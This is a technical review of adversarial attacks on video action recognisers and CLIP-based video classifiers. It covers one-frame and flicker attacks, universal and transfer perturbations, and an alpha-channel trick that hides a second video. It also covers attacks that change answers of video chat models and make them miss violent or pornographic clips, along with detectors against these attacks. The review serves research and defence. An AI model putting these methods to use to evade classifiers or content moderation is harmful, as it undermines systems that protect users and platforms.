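In I3D and SlowFast, a frame's vulnerability depends heavily on its position. The vulnerable frames are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 in I3D, and 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29 in SlowFast. This pattern comes from how the networks save computation. I3D's first two layers compress 32 frames into eight positions. The first layer reads five frames at a time, and its weights for the fifth frame are on average three to ten times as large as those for the other four. One frame in four therefore provides most of the information, so the effect of altering one of these frames is diluted by a factor closer to eight than 32. Later layers then mix the eight positions.

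SlowFast has two branches, one that takes every frame and another that takes only every fourth. Its vulnerable frames are exactly those that both branches use. The first layers of ir-CSN process all frames the same way, and the model is vulnerable at every frame position. With a budget of 16, even the least effective position gave a success rate of 75.4%. An attacker can find the weak positions without computing gradients, by adding strong random noise to one frame at a time in about 100 clips.

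I3D is just as vulnerable to the attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021), which also distorts the shape of the picture and searches for the most influential frames. The paper reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 with one altered frame.

One altered frame is on screen for 33 to 40 milliseconds. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 people pairs of clips and asked whether they noticed a difference. The participants reported a difference less often for the attacked videos than for pairs of identical clips, although they spotted many of the stronger perturbations when shown the altered frame as a still image. People watching a video therefore can't be relied on to notice this attack.

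The attacker has to alter a frame that the recogniser uses. If a CLIP-based video classifier selects eight frames from a 250-frame clip, a frame picked at random has about a 3% chance of being among them. A white-box attacker knows the selection rule, but an attacker without access to the finished classifier may not. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), which attacks models that answer questions about videos, gives differences in frame selection as a reason why altering only specific frames may fail.

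Hwang and colleagues have a partial answer for live video, where the attacker doesn't know at which frame the recogniser's clip begins. They add a universal perturbation to four frames in every 32, chosen so that one of them always falls on a vulnerable position. With a perturbation computed from 1,000 videos, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on I3D and SlowFast. But their universal attacks need perturbation budgets of 32 to 64, four to eight times the usual 8.

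### Shifting the colour of whole frames

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) alter every frame by adding one amount of red, one of green and one of blue to all its pixels. The amounts vary from frame to frame. The version of I3D they attacked takes 90 frames, so the whole perturbation consists of 270 numbers. An ordinary dense attack on the same input could adjust about 13.5 million.

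Their attack minimises

$$\lambda\big(\beta_1D_1(\delta)+\beta_2D_2(\delta)\big)+\ell(x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $\ell$ drops to zero once another label leads the correct one by a chosen margin. The other two terms make the flicker harder to notice:

$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2,\qquad D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t\Big(\lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert^2+\lVert\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}\rVert^2\Big).$$

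$D_1$ penalises large colour shifts, while $D_2$ penalises differences between neighbouring frames and sudden changes of direction. In one juggling video, minimising $D_2$ alone gave a larger average shift (7.45% of the colour range) than minimising $D_1$ alone (2.97%), but Pony and colleagues found the smoother version less noticeable.

On Kinetics-400, a flicker computed separately for each video fooled I3D on every video, with an average shift of 1.0% of the colour range, or about 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. It fooled R(2+1)D on 93.0% of videos, with an average shift of 2.4%. A universal flicker, which is the same for every video, fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos but needed an average shift of 15.5%, or about 40 out of 255. A version of the universal flicker that doesn't need to be synchronised with the video had a success rate of 83.1%.

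Strong flickering alone accounts for some of the universal attack's success. When Pony and colleagues switched the colours at random between the largest and smallest offsets in the computed flicker, I3D misclassified 48.0% of the videos, roughly half the rate for the computed sequence.

Because the perturbation is only a change of tint, ordinary lighting can produce it. Pony and colleagues put a colour-changing LED bulb in a room where a camera sent video to I3D, and the network's prediction changed from "ironing" to "drawing" while the bulb produced the pattern. They give examples but no success rate for this set-up, and people in the room can see the universal version of the lighting.

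Reports differ on how visible the digital version is. An earlier version of the paper, *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (2020), calls the change practically unnoticeable, while the later one claims this only for some cases. Participants in Hwang and colleagues' viewing test easily detected the flickering.

Flickering may work less well on a classifier like ViFi-CLIP, which averages its frame embeddings. Frame order doesn't affect the average, so the flicker cannot act as a false motion signal. Each tint would have to move its own frame's embedding towards the wrong label, and the attacker controls only three colour values per frame. A high success rate on I3D is little evidence that the attack would work on ViFi-CLIP.

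### A dense pattern that works wherever a clip begins

A surveillance system divides a continuous stream into clips, and an attacker who adds a precomputed pattern to the stream does not know where each clip starts. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations for overlapping clips that started at different frames, then compared the perturbations for the same frame. When a frame was number 5 in one clip and number 9 in the other, the correlation between its two perturbations was only 0.39. Misaligning a perturbation with the recogniser's clip can therefore make it ineffective.

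Their solution is to train a second neural network, a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into a 16-frame perturbation $p=G(z)$ with no value above 10. The attacker adds $p$ to the stream over and over. To make it work from any starting point, training shifts the frames of $p$ in a circle by every possible offset $o$, so that frames leaving one end return at the other. If $R_o(p)$ is the shifted perturbation and $Q_y$ the probability of the correct label, training minimises

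$$\sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big[\lambda\sum_{x\in A}-\log\big(1-Q_y(x+R_o(p))\big)+\sum_{x\in B}-\log Q_y(x+R_o(p))\Big].$$

The set $A$ contains clips of the action the attacker wants to hide, and $B$ contains clips of all other actions. The second sum keeps the labels for clips in $B$ correct, so that a sudden increase in strange results doesn't reveal the attack.

The attack targeted C3D, which takes 16 frames as input. On UCF-101, the attack tried to hide the action "applying lipstick". C3D misclassified 84% of the lipstick clips, averaged over all starting points, and still labelled 87.5% of the other clips correctly. Its accuracy without an attack was 96.1%, so the side effects were noticeable but modest. Without the circular shifts, the attack hid the action 84.5% of the time when it was aligned with the clip and 68.3% on average. The shifts made a bigger difference on Jester, where they raised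 the average misclassification rate for "sliding hand right" from 52.4% to 85.1%.

Li and colleagues then forced all 16 frames to carry the same pattern. On UCF-101 this worked about as well as the changing pattern. On Jester the success rate for "shaking hands" fell from 79.0% to 70.9%, and C3D labelled only 54.8% of the other gestures correctly. This difference is consistent with the content of the datasets. The scenery often identifies a UCF-101 action, and one fixed pattern can mask that scenery, but hiding a Jester gesture requires disturbing its motion over time.

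### What attention between frames could change

CLIP-based video classifiers that exchange information between frames may lose the protection that averaging gives. Suppose an attacker alters one of eight frames, which lowers that frame's similarity difference by 0.11. The altered frame also affects how the network encodes the seven clean frames, lowering each of their differences by 0.03. The total drop is 0.32, so the average falls by 0.04 even though no single frame's difference changed very much.

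Attention can also give the altered frame more weight. In X-CLIP, each frame's message token computes from the tokens' contents how much to take from every other. If eight tokens have equal scores, each gets 12.5% of the weight. A perturbation that raises one token's score by 2 raises its share to

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+7}\approx 51\%.$$

In Open-VCLIP, the influence of an altered frame spreads by only one frame per layer. A trained network might also learn to give little weight to a frame that doesn't fit the others. An experiment is therefore needed to measure how much a single altered frame can change these models' outputs. The natural choice is to run Hwang and colleagues' attack on ViFi-CLIP, X-CLIP and Open-VCLIP with the same clips and budget.

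The results on newer models don't show how they respond to one altered frame, because VCR-Bench includes neither a one-frame nor a flickering attack. This applies to its success rates for ActionCLIP and the transformer TimeSformer, and to the 69.1% that Plinskiy and colleagues report for VideoMAE, another transformer.

Attacks on models that generate text about videos provide some indirect evidence. In *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024), the probability that LLaVA-OneVision produces the attacker's chosen word rises with the share of altered key frames, but the effect is weaker than on models that take single images. *VidDoS* (2026) attributes a similar weakness to frame selection and averaging, which dilute faint noise spread across the picture, so it uses a perturbation concentrated in a visible patch instead. Both papers fit the dilution argument, but changing generated text is a different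 task from changing the label a clip receives.

### What each pattern leaves for a detector

The fewer frames an attacker alters against a classifier that averages across frames, the more each one has to differ from the clean frames, which makes it easier to spot. In the archery example, with the temperature at 0.01, the single altered frame at −0.29 would on its own give "archery" a probability of practically zero, whereas each frame of the dense version at −0.01 would still give it 27%. A recurrent network's running predictions are less clear evidence of which frame was altered, because they may stay wrong through the clean frames that follow. A detector that classifies each frame separately avoids this carry-over, but if it uses an image model that the attacker didn't target, it may classify the altered frame the same way as the clean ones and miss it.

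Flickering changes the colour of a video over time but leaves no pattern within a frame. In the single-video attack on I3D, the average change from one frame to the next was 0.83% of the colour range, or about 2 out of 255. Naeh and colleagues argue that detectors looking for unusual patterns in single images would miss the attack because changes in lighting and a camera's automatic exposure also shift the colour of whole frames. The universal flicker changes the colour by about 40 out of 255 between frames and should be much easier to find.

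A dense attack leaves no clean frame for comparison. If every frame carries the same pattern $p$, the pattern even cancels out when a detector subtracts one frame from the next:

$$(x_{t+1}+p)-(x_t+p)=x_{t+1}-x_t .$$

Except in pixels at the ends of the colour range, the differences match those of the clean video. Smoothing over time doesn't help much against dense attacks either. When Plinskiy and colleagues applied a temporal median filter, the success rate of I-FGSM rose from 93.0% to 94.6%.

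The model's outputs on a densely attacked video may still be inconsistent. Some attacks cause this deliberately. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), for example, adds a term that pushes the vectors of neighbouring attacked frames apart to disrupt the models that use them. Li and colleagues suggest classifying consecutive frames as still images and checking whether their labels are consistent. They expect this to work on UCF-101 but less well on Jester.

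## Can an attack succeed without access to the classifier?

An attack can succeed without access to the classifier, at least against older networks. Researchers have changed several convolutional networks' labels for more than half of the test videos without computing gradients on those networks. Most of these tests allowed changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, twice the usual budget. CLIP-based video classifiers carry an added risk because an attacker can use the public CLIP encoders as the surrogate model.

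### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning usually changes each layer of an encoder only a little. If $f_i$ is layer $i$ of the public encoder and $h_i$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to its output, the same layer in the finished classifier computes

$$v_i=f_i(v_{i-1})+h_i(v_{i-1}).$$

*From Pretrain to Pain* uses this formula to show where a transfer attack goes wrong. The gradient the attacker needs contains the derivatives of $f_i+h_i$ for every layer, but the attacker can compute only those of $f_i$. If the designers freeze the encoder and train only what comes after it, every $h_i$ is zero, and the attacker can compute exactly how a pixel change will affect the encoder's output.

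Even a poor approximation of the gradient can be useful. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry. Suppose that all colour values matter equally and that the public encoder gives the right sign for 55% of them. The 45% with the wrong sign cancel most of the effect, leaving 10% of what the attack would achieve with every sign correct. On an input of 1.2 million values, that is still about a hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size. Such an attack may fail at a small perturbation budget and succeed at a larger one.

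How well a perturbation transfers should depend on how much of CLIP the designers retrained. Open-VCLIP mixes CLIP's original weights with fine-tuned ones, so one could test this by computing perturbations on public CLIP and measuring their success rate against Open-VCLIP at several values of the mixing weight $\lambda$.

An attacker who has the encoder but doesn't know the labels has to move the video's vector further than one who knows them. In the earlier example with two labels, a shift of about 0.07 in the right direction was enough. With vectors of 512 numbers, a shift in a random direction typically has only $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 4%, of its length in the useful direction, so it would have to be about 1.5 long, which means turning the vector by roughly 100 degrees. This overstates the difficulty, since a classifier with 400 labels has 399 wrong ones and any of them will do, but the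 shift still has to be large.

### How TVA attacks the encoder

The method in *From Pretrain to Pain*, called TVA (Transferable Video Attack), produces such shifts. It requires the public encoder and the video, but not the classifier's weights, training data, labels or outputs. The attacker must know or guess which encoder the classifier was built from.

TVA encodes the clean video into one vector $z_t$ per frame. It then changes the pixels step by step, as PGD does, to increase the sum of three losses. The simplest is the total L1 distance between the clean vectors and the attacked vectors $z'_t$, written $\lVert z'-z\rVert_1$.

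The contrastive loss measures how well one can match each clean frame to its own attacked version:

$$L_{\text{clean}\to\text{adv}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right attacked frame out of $n$. With four frames, if the exponent is 3 for the right match and 1 for each of the others, the probability is 71%. If the attack lowers the right match's exponent to 1, the probability drops to 25%, which is no better than guessing, and the loss rises from 0.34 to 1.39. TVA raises this loss to separate a frame from its attacked version, whereas CLIP's training lowers a similar loss to bring images and their texts together.

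A second version of the loss runs in the opposite direction, from the attacked frame to its clean original, and TVA averages the two. According to the paper's derivation, the version above only pushes an attacked vector away from its clean original, while the reverse version also pulls it towards the clean vectors of other frames. But the derivation overlooks that each attacked vector also appears in the denominators of the other frames' terms, which pull it towards those frames' clean vectors too. The two versions therefore differ less than the theorem suggests, though they still weight the frames differently. The experiments are better evidence for averaging, which lowered the victims' scores more than the one-way version did.

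The last term is the temporal consistency loss, which grows as neighbouring attacked frames become less alike:

$$L_{\text{TC}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z'_t,z'_{t+1})\big).$$

### Results on action detectors

The largest effects came from attacks on temporal action detectors, which find the actions in a long video and mark where each one starts and ends. They are usually scored by mean average precision, which depends on both the labels and the timing. All four detectors in the table use VideoMAE, and TVA computed its perturbations on the public version of that encoder. The scores are percentages on THUMOS14, a long-video dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

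| Detector | Encoder | No attack | I-FGSM | TVA with MI-FGSM | TVA with FTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | frozen | 50.40 | 7.59 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| TriDet | frozen | 49.85 | 6.94 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DyFADet | frozen | 49.85 | 8.29 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.17 | 21.08 | 4.07 | 3.05 |

(MI-FGSM is a form of I-FGSM that carries momentum over from earlier steps. FTM mixes disturbances into the encoder's features while it computes the attack.)

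AdaTAD is the most informative victim because its encoder is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning gave it some protection. After the plain I-FGSM attack, AdaTAD kept 40% of its original score, while the three detectors with frozen encoders kept about 15%. With TVA and MI-FGSM, AdaTAD kept 8% and the others kept 0.6%. AdaTAD's fall from 53.17% to 3.05% shows that a perturbation can survive fine-tuning, but AdaTAD adapts VideoMAE by training only a small share of its parameters. ViFi-CLIP retrains far more, so the same attack might transfer less well to it.

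VideoMAE was also trained without text. These results support the general argument about public encoders, but they don't measure how CLIP's encoders behave. A drop in mean average precision also differs from an attack success rate, because a detector's score can fall when it misplaces the start of an action it labels correctly.

The temporal consistency loss contributed little to the attack. With I-FGSM, the average score of the four detectors was 10.98% when the attack used only the distance between vectors. Adding the contrastive loss lowered it to 4.00%, while adding the temporal loss instead lowered it to 9.90%. With all three terms, it was 3.32%. An attacker who wanted to avoid making neighbouring frames disagree could drop the temporal term with little effect on the score.

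### Perturbations computed on still images

An attacker may not need a video model. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues used a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet photographs to compute a universal perturbation called BTC-UAP. It has 32 frames, and the attacker repeats it until it covers the whole video.

To compute it, they take a photograph $x$ and add frame $n$ of the perturbation, $\delta_n$. If $F$ gives the features at one layer of the image model, they minimise

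$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\big(F(x+\eta_k),F(x+\delta_n)\big)+\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\cos\big(F(x+\delta_n),F(x+\delta_{n+j})\big).$$

The first sum moves the attacked picture's features away from those of the original. Random noise $\eta_k$ is added to the original so that the perturbation doesn't fit one photograph too closely. The second sum takes copies of the same photograph, each with a different perturbation frame, treats them as a short video, and makes their features differ. The training set has 10 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, and each photograph updates one frame of the perturbation, so every frame gets about 312 updates in a single pass.

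When Kim and colleagues added the perturbation to clips from UCF-101, neighbouring frames became much less similar, as measured by an image model. The attack worked about equally well when they shifted the perturbation by up to eight frames, so an attacker would not need to know where the recogniser's clip begins. Using only two alternating frames also gave comparable results.

### Keeping the frames' gradients aligned

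*Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (Li, Ni and Pang, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its attack, BMTC, makes the gradients of neighbouring frames more alike. It first blends each frame (80%) with the background of a video from another class (20%). The background of a surfing video, for example, can make the model classify a clip of something else as surfing. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the background.

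PGD then adjusts the blended frames in ten steps, each followed by a return to the budget of 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. A colour value of 200 blended with a background value of 50 becomes 170, for instance, and the budget brings it back to 184. The attack raises a loss that favours the background's action over the correct one, plus a term for the similarity of the gradients $g_t$ of neighbouring frames:

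$$L_{\text{TGC}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(g_t,g_{t+1}).$$

Similar gradients lead to similar pixel changes, so the perturbation varies less from frame to frame. Without this term, the average success rate on UCF-101 fell from 66.3% to 55.5%.

Both attacks used a budget of 16/255 and targeted the same six victim models, all convolutional networks trained for action recognition. The table gives the percentage of videos that each victim misclassified. The BTC-UAP perturbation comes from ImageNet photographs, and the BMTC figures are averages over surrogates whose design differs from the victim's.

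| Victim | BTC-UAP, UCF-101 | BMTC, UCF-101 | BTC-UAP, Kinetics-400 | BMTC, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-50 | 49.01 | 68.32 | 83.26 | 81.63 |
| SlowFast-101 | 36.98 | 67.82 | 77.63 | 81.00 |
| TPN-50 | 65.37 | 60.40 | 93.49 | 81.13 |
| TPN-101 | 47.67 | 52.97 | 86.23 | 74.75 |
| NL-50 | 49.41 | 77.23 | 68.27 | 70.50 |
| NL-101 | 63.34 | 71.29 | 66.97 | 65.13 |
| Average | 51.96 | 66.34 | 79.31 | 75.69 |

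BTC-UAP, a single pattern made from photographs, did about as well on Kinetics-400 as the perturbations that BMTC computed separately for each video, but it did worse on UCF-101. The success of both methods suggests that a transfer attack can work whether or not it makes neighbouring frames disagree. These findings are compatible because BTC-UAP acts on the features of an image model, while BMTC acts on the gradients of a video model.

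The comparison is rough. BMTC's tests used one video per class, and every victim model had classified each video correctly, so its UCF-101 results come from 101 videos. Kim and colleagues don't mention filtering videos this way, and their Kinetics-400 models classified only 71.4% of clean videos correctly. If their 79.31% success rate counts videos that were misclassified before the attack, the rate on the remaining videos would be about 71%, and the same correction would lower their UCF-101 average to about 47%. They may have excluded such videos, since some of their weakest attacks on UCF-101 have success rates slightly below the victim's error rate on clean videos.

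BMTC also had more access than a pure transfer attack. The network that chooses backgrounds learns partly from how well its choices fool three models that Li and colleagues call black-box targets. The attacker needs these models' outputs during training, but not their gradients. If the same models were used in the final test, the results would somewhat overstate how well the attack works for someone who has never queried the victim model.

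BMTC also worked on four transformers. With TPN as the surrogate, its success rates on Kinetics-400 were 72.5% for VTN, 66.5% for TimeSformer, 60.0% for Motionformer and 68.3% for VideoSwin. The attack can therefore transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. This is relevant to CLIP because many of its image encoders are transformers, although none of the four models tested is a CLIP-based classifier.

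### The effect of a smaller budget

A budget of 16/255 makes transfer look easier than it would be under the 8/255 that VCR-Bench uses. Li and colleagues varied the budget on UCF-101 for 12 pairs of surrogate and victim. Averaged over those pairs, the success rates were:

| Budget (out of 255) | Average success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.4% | 0% to 13.9% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 15.8% to 39.6% |
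| 16 | 66.3% | 52.5% to 78.2% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 84.2% to 100% |

Halving the budget from 16 to 8 more than halves the success rate. By comparison, Kim and Um's white-box attack reduced plain CLIP to 0.0% accuracy on UCF-101 frames with a budget of 4. The gap is very large, but the attacks targeted different models, so we can't tell how much of it comes from access to the weights.

Ordinary PGD transfers poorly even with a perturbation limit of 16. PGD perturbations computed on TPN-101 fooled the NL and SlowFast models on only 10% to 15% of UCF-101 videos, while BMTC fooled the same models on 64% to 76%. A low success rate for PGD is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe from transfer attacks.

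This makes the TVA results at 8/255 more striking. Unlike BMTC, TVA had the advantage of using the victims' starting encoder as its surrogate. If CLIP-based classifiers behave like AdaTAD, an attacker who starts from public CLIP should do better than one who starts from an unrelated video network. Comparing the two surrogates on ViFi-CLIP, with the same clips and budget, would show how much the shared encoder adds to the attack's success.

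### With thousands of queries, or none

Attacks that rely on the classifier's outputs don't need a surrogate model, but they can take thousands of queries. Zhipeng Wei and colleagues' 2020 heuristic attack needs fewer because it searches for the most useful frames and alters only salient regions within them.

Attacks can still need thousands of queries. In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran several query-based attacks on C3D with UCF-101. One that adds computed "bullet-screen" comments, which scroll across the picture, succeeded on 72% of videos with an average of 3,968 queries. PatchAttack, which places coloured patches on the frames, succeeded on 68% with 6,524 queries, and a watermark attack succeeded on 58% with 668. A service could make such attacks impractical by limiting or monitoring uploads.

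FeatureFool itself needs no queries. The attacker takes any second video and finds the frame with the most motion. Guided back-propagation then shows which pixels in that frame contribute most to a network's output. It keeps only positive contributions, so the resulting pattern looks like a faint sketch of the frame's main shapes. The attacker adds the same scaled pattern to every frame of the target video. The pattern can only make pixels brighter.

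On 100 videos from each of UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, the attack succeeded 70% to 72% of the time on C3D and 72% to 74% on I3D. In those tests, the pattern came from a network with the same architecture and training dataset as the victim, an advantage a true outsider would not have. Patterns from I3D succeeded 65% to 68% of the time on C3D, and patterns from C3D succeeded 64% to 66% of the time on I3D. When the network had the victim's architecture but a different training dataset, the success rate was 64% to 70%. With 100 videos, the margin of error is about 9 points, so these tests show that the attack transfers but give little indication of how much its success rate drops.

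FeatureFool's perturbations are also larger than the usual budget of 8/255. Tang and colleagues measure picture quality by PSNR, a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean smaller changes. The average on C3D and UCF-101 was 29.03 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 9 out of 255. An 8/255 budget would guarantee at least 30.07 decibels, even if every value changed by the full 8. The 70% on C3D is therefore not comparable with results at 8/255.

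The choice of frame matters more than the choice of video. Taking the pattern from a randomly chosen frame lowered the attack's success rate on UCF-101 from 70% to 53% for C3D and from 74% to 57% for I3D. A randomly chosen source video worked as well as one picked for its similarity to the target.

### Evidence from chat models

Several attacks that use vision-language encoders target chat models, which pass the encoder's output to a language model to answer questions about a video or describe it. An attack succeeds in these tests if it changes the model's answer. The results show that perturbations can affect a model through its encoder, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed against classifiers that compare a video with a fixed list of labels.

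*From Pretrain to Pain* used LanguageBind, a public model that matches videos with text, as the surrogate for attacking Video-LLaVA, a chat model built on it. With a budget of 8/255, TVA changed 42.1% of the correct answers across the 20 tasks of the MVBench benchmark, compared with 29.5% for I-FGSM. On SEED-Bench questions about which action a video shows, TVA changed 71.9% of the correct answers, compared with 46.9% for I-FGSM.

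The 71.9% result comes closest to action recognition, but it seems to rest on only 32 questions. Most of the percentages for that task are multiples of 1/32, and 71.9% is 23 out of 32. The test used 100 videos, so Video-LLaVA probably answered only about a third correctly before the attack. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, which a small disturbance could easily change.

TVA's lead over other attacks also depended on the model. On action questions, MI-FGSM changed 66.1% of the correct answers of VideoChat2, another chat model, while TVA changed 57.1%. TVA changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's, using a budget of 16/255 and, as the surrogate, SigLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP. An attacker can therefore have some success even against a commercial model whose encoder isn't public.

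*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) also uses LanguageBind, to attack models that describe driving scenes. Its method, STCA, first alters objects in the frames that best match a caption. A later stage makes LanguageBind's features of consecutive frames less alike, mainly in moving regions. On the nuScenes dataset, this stage raised the success rate from 57.6% to 83% for Video-LLaVA, from 64.7% to 96.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 37.6% to 47.1% for Dolphin, a model made for driving.

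The later stage also adds more perturbation, so the gains may not come from disrupting temporal consistency. An attack counts as successful when the new description shares few words with the old one. A model that rephrases its answer after a small change to the video could therefore count as fooled even if it still describes the scene correctly. This might help explain why Qwen2.5-VL appears more vulnerable than Video-LLaVA, even though only Video-LLaVA uses the surrogate's encoder.

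The encoder's role is also hard to isolate in *CAVALRY-V*, because that attack aims to disrupt both the visual features and the generated text. Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study in which physical patches transferred especially well between driving models that shared a CLIP-based encoder. A shared encoder isn't always necessary, however. FeatureFool takes its pattern from an ordinary action recogniser, yet it made VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video miss violence, crime or pornography in 70% to 78% of 60 harmful clips.

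### A hidden video for Open-VCLIP

None of the action recognisers discussed so far is based on CLIP. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacks one that is, Open-VCLIP, without using its weights or outputs. The method hides a complete second video in the file, so it isn't an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense.

Some video formats store a fourth value for each pixel, alpha, which sets its opacity. A player combines the stored colour $C$ with its background colour $B$ to display

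$$P=\alpha C+(1-\alpha)B.$$

Most vision models accept only red, green and blue, so the preprocessing software discards alpha and passes on $C$. The attacker stores the hidden video as $C$ and sets each pixel's alpha to the visible video's brightness divided by the hidden video's. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.2 in the visible video and 0.8 in the hidden one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Alpha is then 0.25, so on a black background the player shows 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, while the model receives 0.8.

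Alpha can't exceed 1, so the visible video must be darker than the hidden one at every pixel. Yi and colleagues use black-and-white videos, compressing the visible one to brightnesses from 0 to 0.4 and the hidden one to brightnesses from 0.4 to 1.

The test used 6,660 files, each pairing a visible UCF-101 video with a hidden one. Open-VCLIP ranked the hidden video's label first for 71.56% of the files and in the top five for 90.68%. It ranked the visible video's label first for only 0.06%, or about four files. The paper's text reports that the hidden label came first more than 90% of the time, but its results table gives the lower figure. Because the attacker chooses the hidden video, the 71.56% is in effect a success rate for a targeted attack.

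Weng and colleagues reported 87.9% accuracy for Open-VCLIP on ordinary UCF-101 videos. The shortfall of about 16 points is probably because the hidden videos have lost colour and contrast, which makes them harder to classify. Yi and colleagues also describe Open-VCLIP as pretrained on UCF-101, which doesn't match Weng and colleagues' account of fine-tuning it on Kinetics-400. Either way, the model classified the frames it received and was mostly correct. Any recogniser whose software discards alpha would have the same problem, so the result doesn't show how CLIP's encoder responds to small pixel changes. The hidden frames also come from an ordinary video, so they are as consistent with one another as the frames of a clean clip.

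The attack would fail if an upload were converted to MP4, because MP4 files, according to Yi and colleagues, don't store alpha, and viewers would see the hidden video. The visible video is also dim and colourless, which may look odd. The method assumes a black background, but the YouTube and Google Drive players use grey. With a mid-grey background of 0.5, the pixel in the example would appear at about 0.58 instead of 0.2. A simple remedy is for the software to combine each frame with a black background before it discards alpha, so that the classifier receives the same picture as the viewer.

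## Do predictions on neighbouring frames reveal an altered frame?

Predictions on neighbouring frames can reveal an altered frame if the classifier's output on that frame differs from its output on the frames around it. Two detectors published in 2019 test for this. One counts the frames whose label differs from the labels on both sides. The other, AdvIT, rebuilds each frame from earlier ones and compares the classifier's output on the real frame with its output on the rebuilt one. Both were tested on older networks, not on CLIP-based classifiers.

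### Counting frames that disagree with both neighbours

Jia and colleagues take an LSTM-based recogniser and remove the links that carry information from one frame to the next. The network then labels every frame on its own, so errors can't spread to later frames.

A frame counts as an exception if its label differs from that of the frame before it and also from that of the frame after it. The exception index is the share of such frames in the video:

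$$\alpha=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=2}^{T-1}\big[f(n-1)\neq f(n)\ \text{and}\ f(n+1)\neq f(n)\big].$$

$f(n)$ is the label of frame $n$, and the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. (The paper's sum runs to $T$, but the last frame has no next frame to compare it with.) The detector treats the video as clean if $\alpha$ is below 0.175. It reports a sparse attack if $\alpha$ is at least 0.175 but below 0.3, and a dense attack if $\alpha$ is 0.3 or higher.

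Take a ten-frame archery clip in which the network labels every clean frame "archery" (A) and every altered frame "golf swing" (G):

| Altered frames | Labels | Exceptions | α | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A A A G A A A A A A | 1 | 0.1 | Clean |
| 4 and 7 | A A A G A A G A A A | 2 | 0.2 | Sparse attack |
| 4 and 6 | A A A G A G A A A A | 3 | 0.3 | Dense attack |
| 4, 5 and 6 | A A A G G G A A A A | 0 | 0 | Clean |
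| All ten | G G G G G G G G G G | 0 | 0 | Clean |

When the attacker alters frames 4 and 6, frame 5, which is clean, also counts as an exception, and two altered frames are enough for a verdict of "dense attack". Altering frame 5 as well lowers the index to zero, because each of the three altered frames then has at least one neighbour with the same wrong label and doesn't count as an exception.

Runs like this are realistic, since Wei and colleagues fooled their recurrent network on every video by altering the first eight of 40 frames. If those eight frames all receive the same wrong label, the index is zero. Even if each receives a different wrong label, only frames 2 to 8 count, so the index is 7/40, or 0.175. A single altered frame in a 40-frame clip adds only 0.025, although one was enough to fool the network on most videos.

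Jia and colleagues expect predictions on neighbouring frames to differ under attack because a small perturbation grows as it passes through a network's layers. This explains why the output on an altered frame changes, but not why the outputs on two altered neighbours should change in different directions. The dense attack they test, by Li, Song and colleagues, uses a 16-frame pattern that varies from frame to frame and is designed to change C3D's label for a whole clip. Such a pattern may well cause a different network to label neighbouring frames differently, but other dense attacks may not.

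A dense attack on a classifier that averages frame vectors, such as ViFi-CLIP, pushes all the vectors in the same direction. The frames could then agree on the wrong label at least as well as they agreed on the right one. The thresholds would also be coarse for so few frames. With eight frames, one disagreeing frame gives an index of 0.125, and the detector passes the video as clean.

### Checking the UCF-101 results

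To choose the threshold for an attack, Jia and colleagues took 500 clean UCF-101 videos and made a sparse and a dense attacked version of each, 1,500 videos in total. They report precision, the share of flagged videos that really were attacked, and recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They chose 0.175 because it had the highest F1 score, 77%, with 68% precision and 88% recall. The reported figures don't fit a set of 1,000 attacked and 500 clean videos. At the lowest threshold, 0.075, recall is 95%, so the detector flagged 950 attacked videos. Precision is 58%, so it must also have flagged about 688 clean videos, but there were only 500. The last column below repeats this calculation for each threshold.

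| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean videos flagged, if 1,000 were attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 58% | 95% | 72% | 688 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 95% | 74% | 633 |
| 0.125 | 60% | 90% | 73% | 600 |
| 0.15 | 63% | 89% | 74% | 523 |
| 0.175 | 68% | 88% | 77% | 414 |
| 0.20 | 66% | 75% | 71% | 386 |
| 0.225 | 70% | 71% | 71% | 304 |
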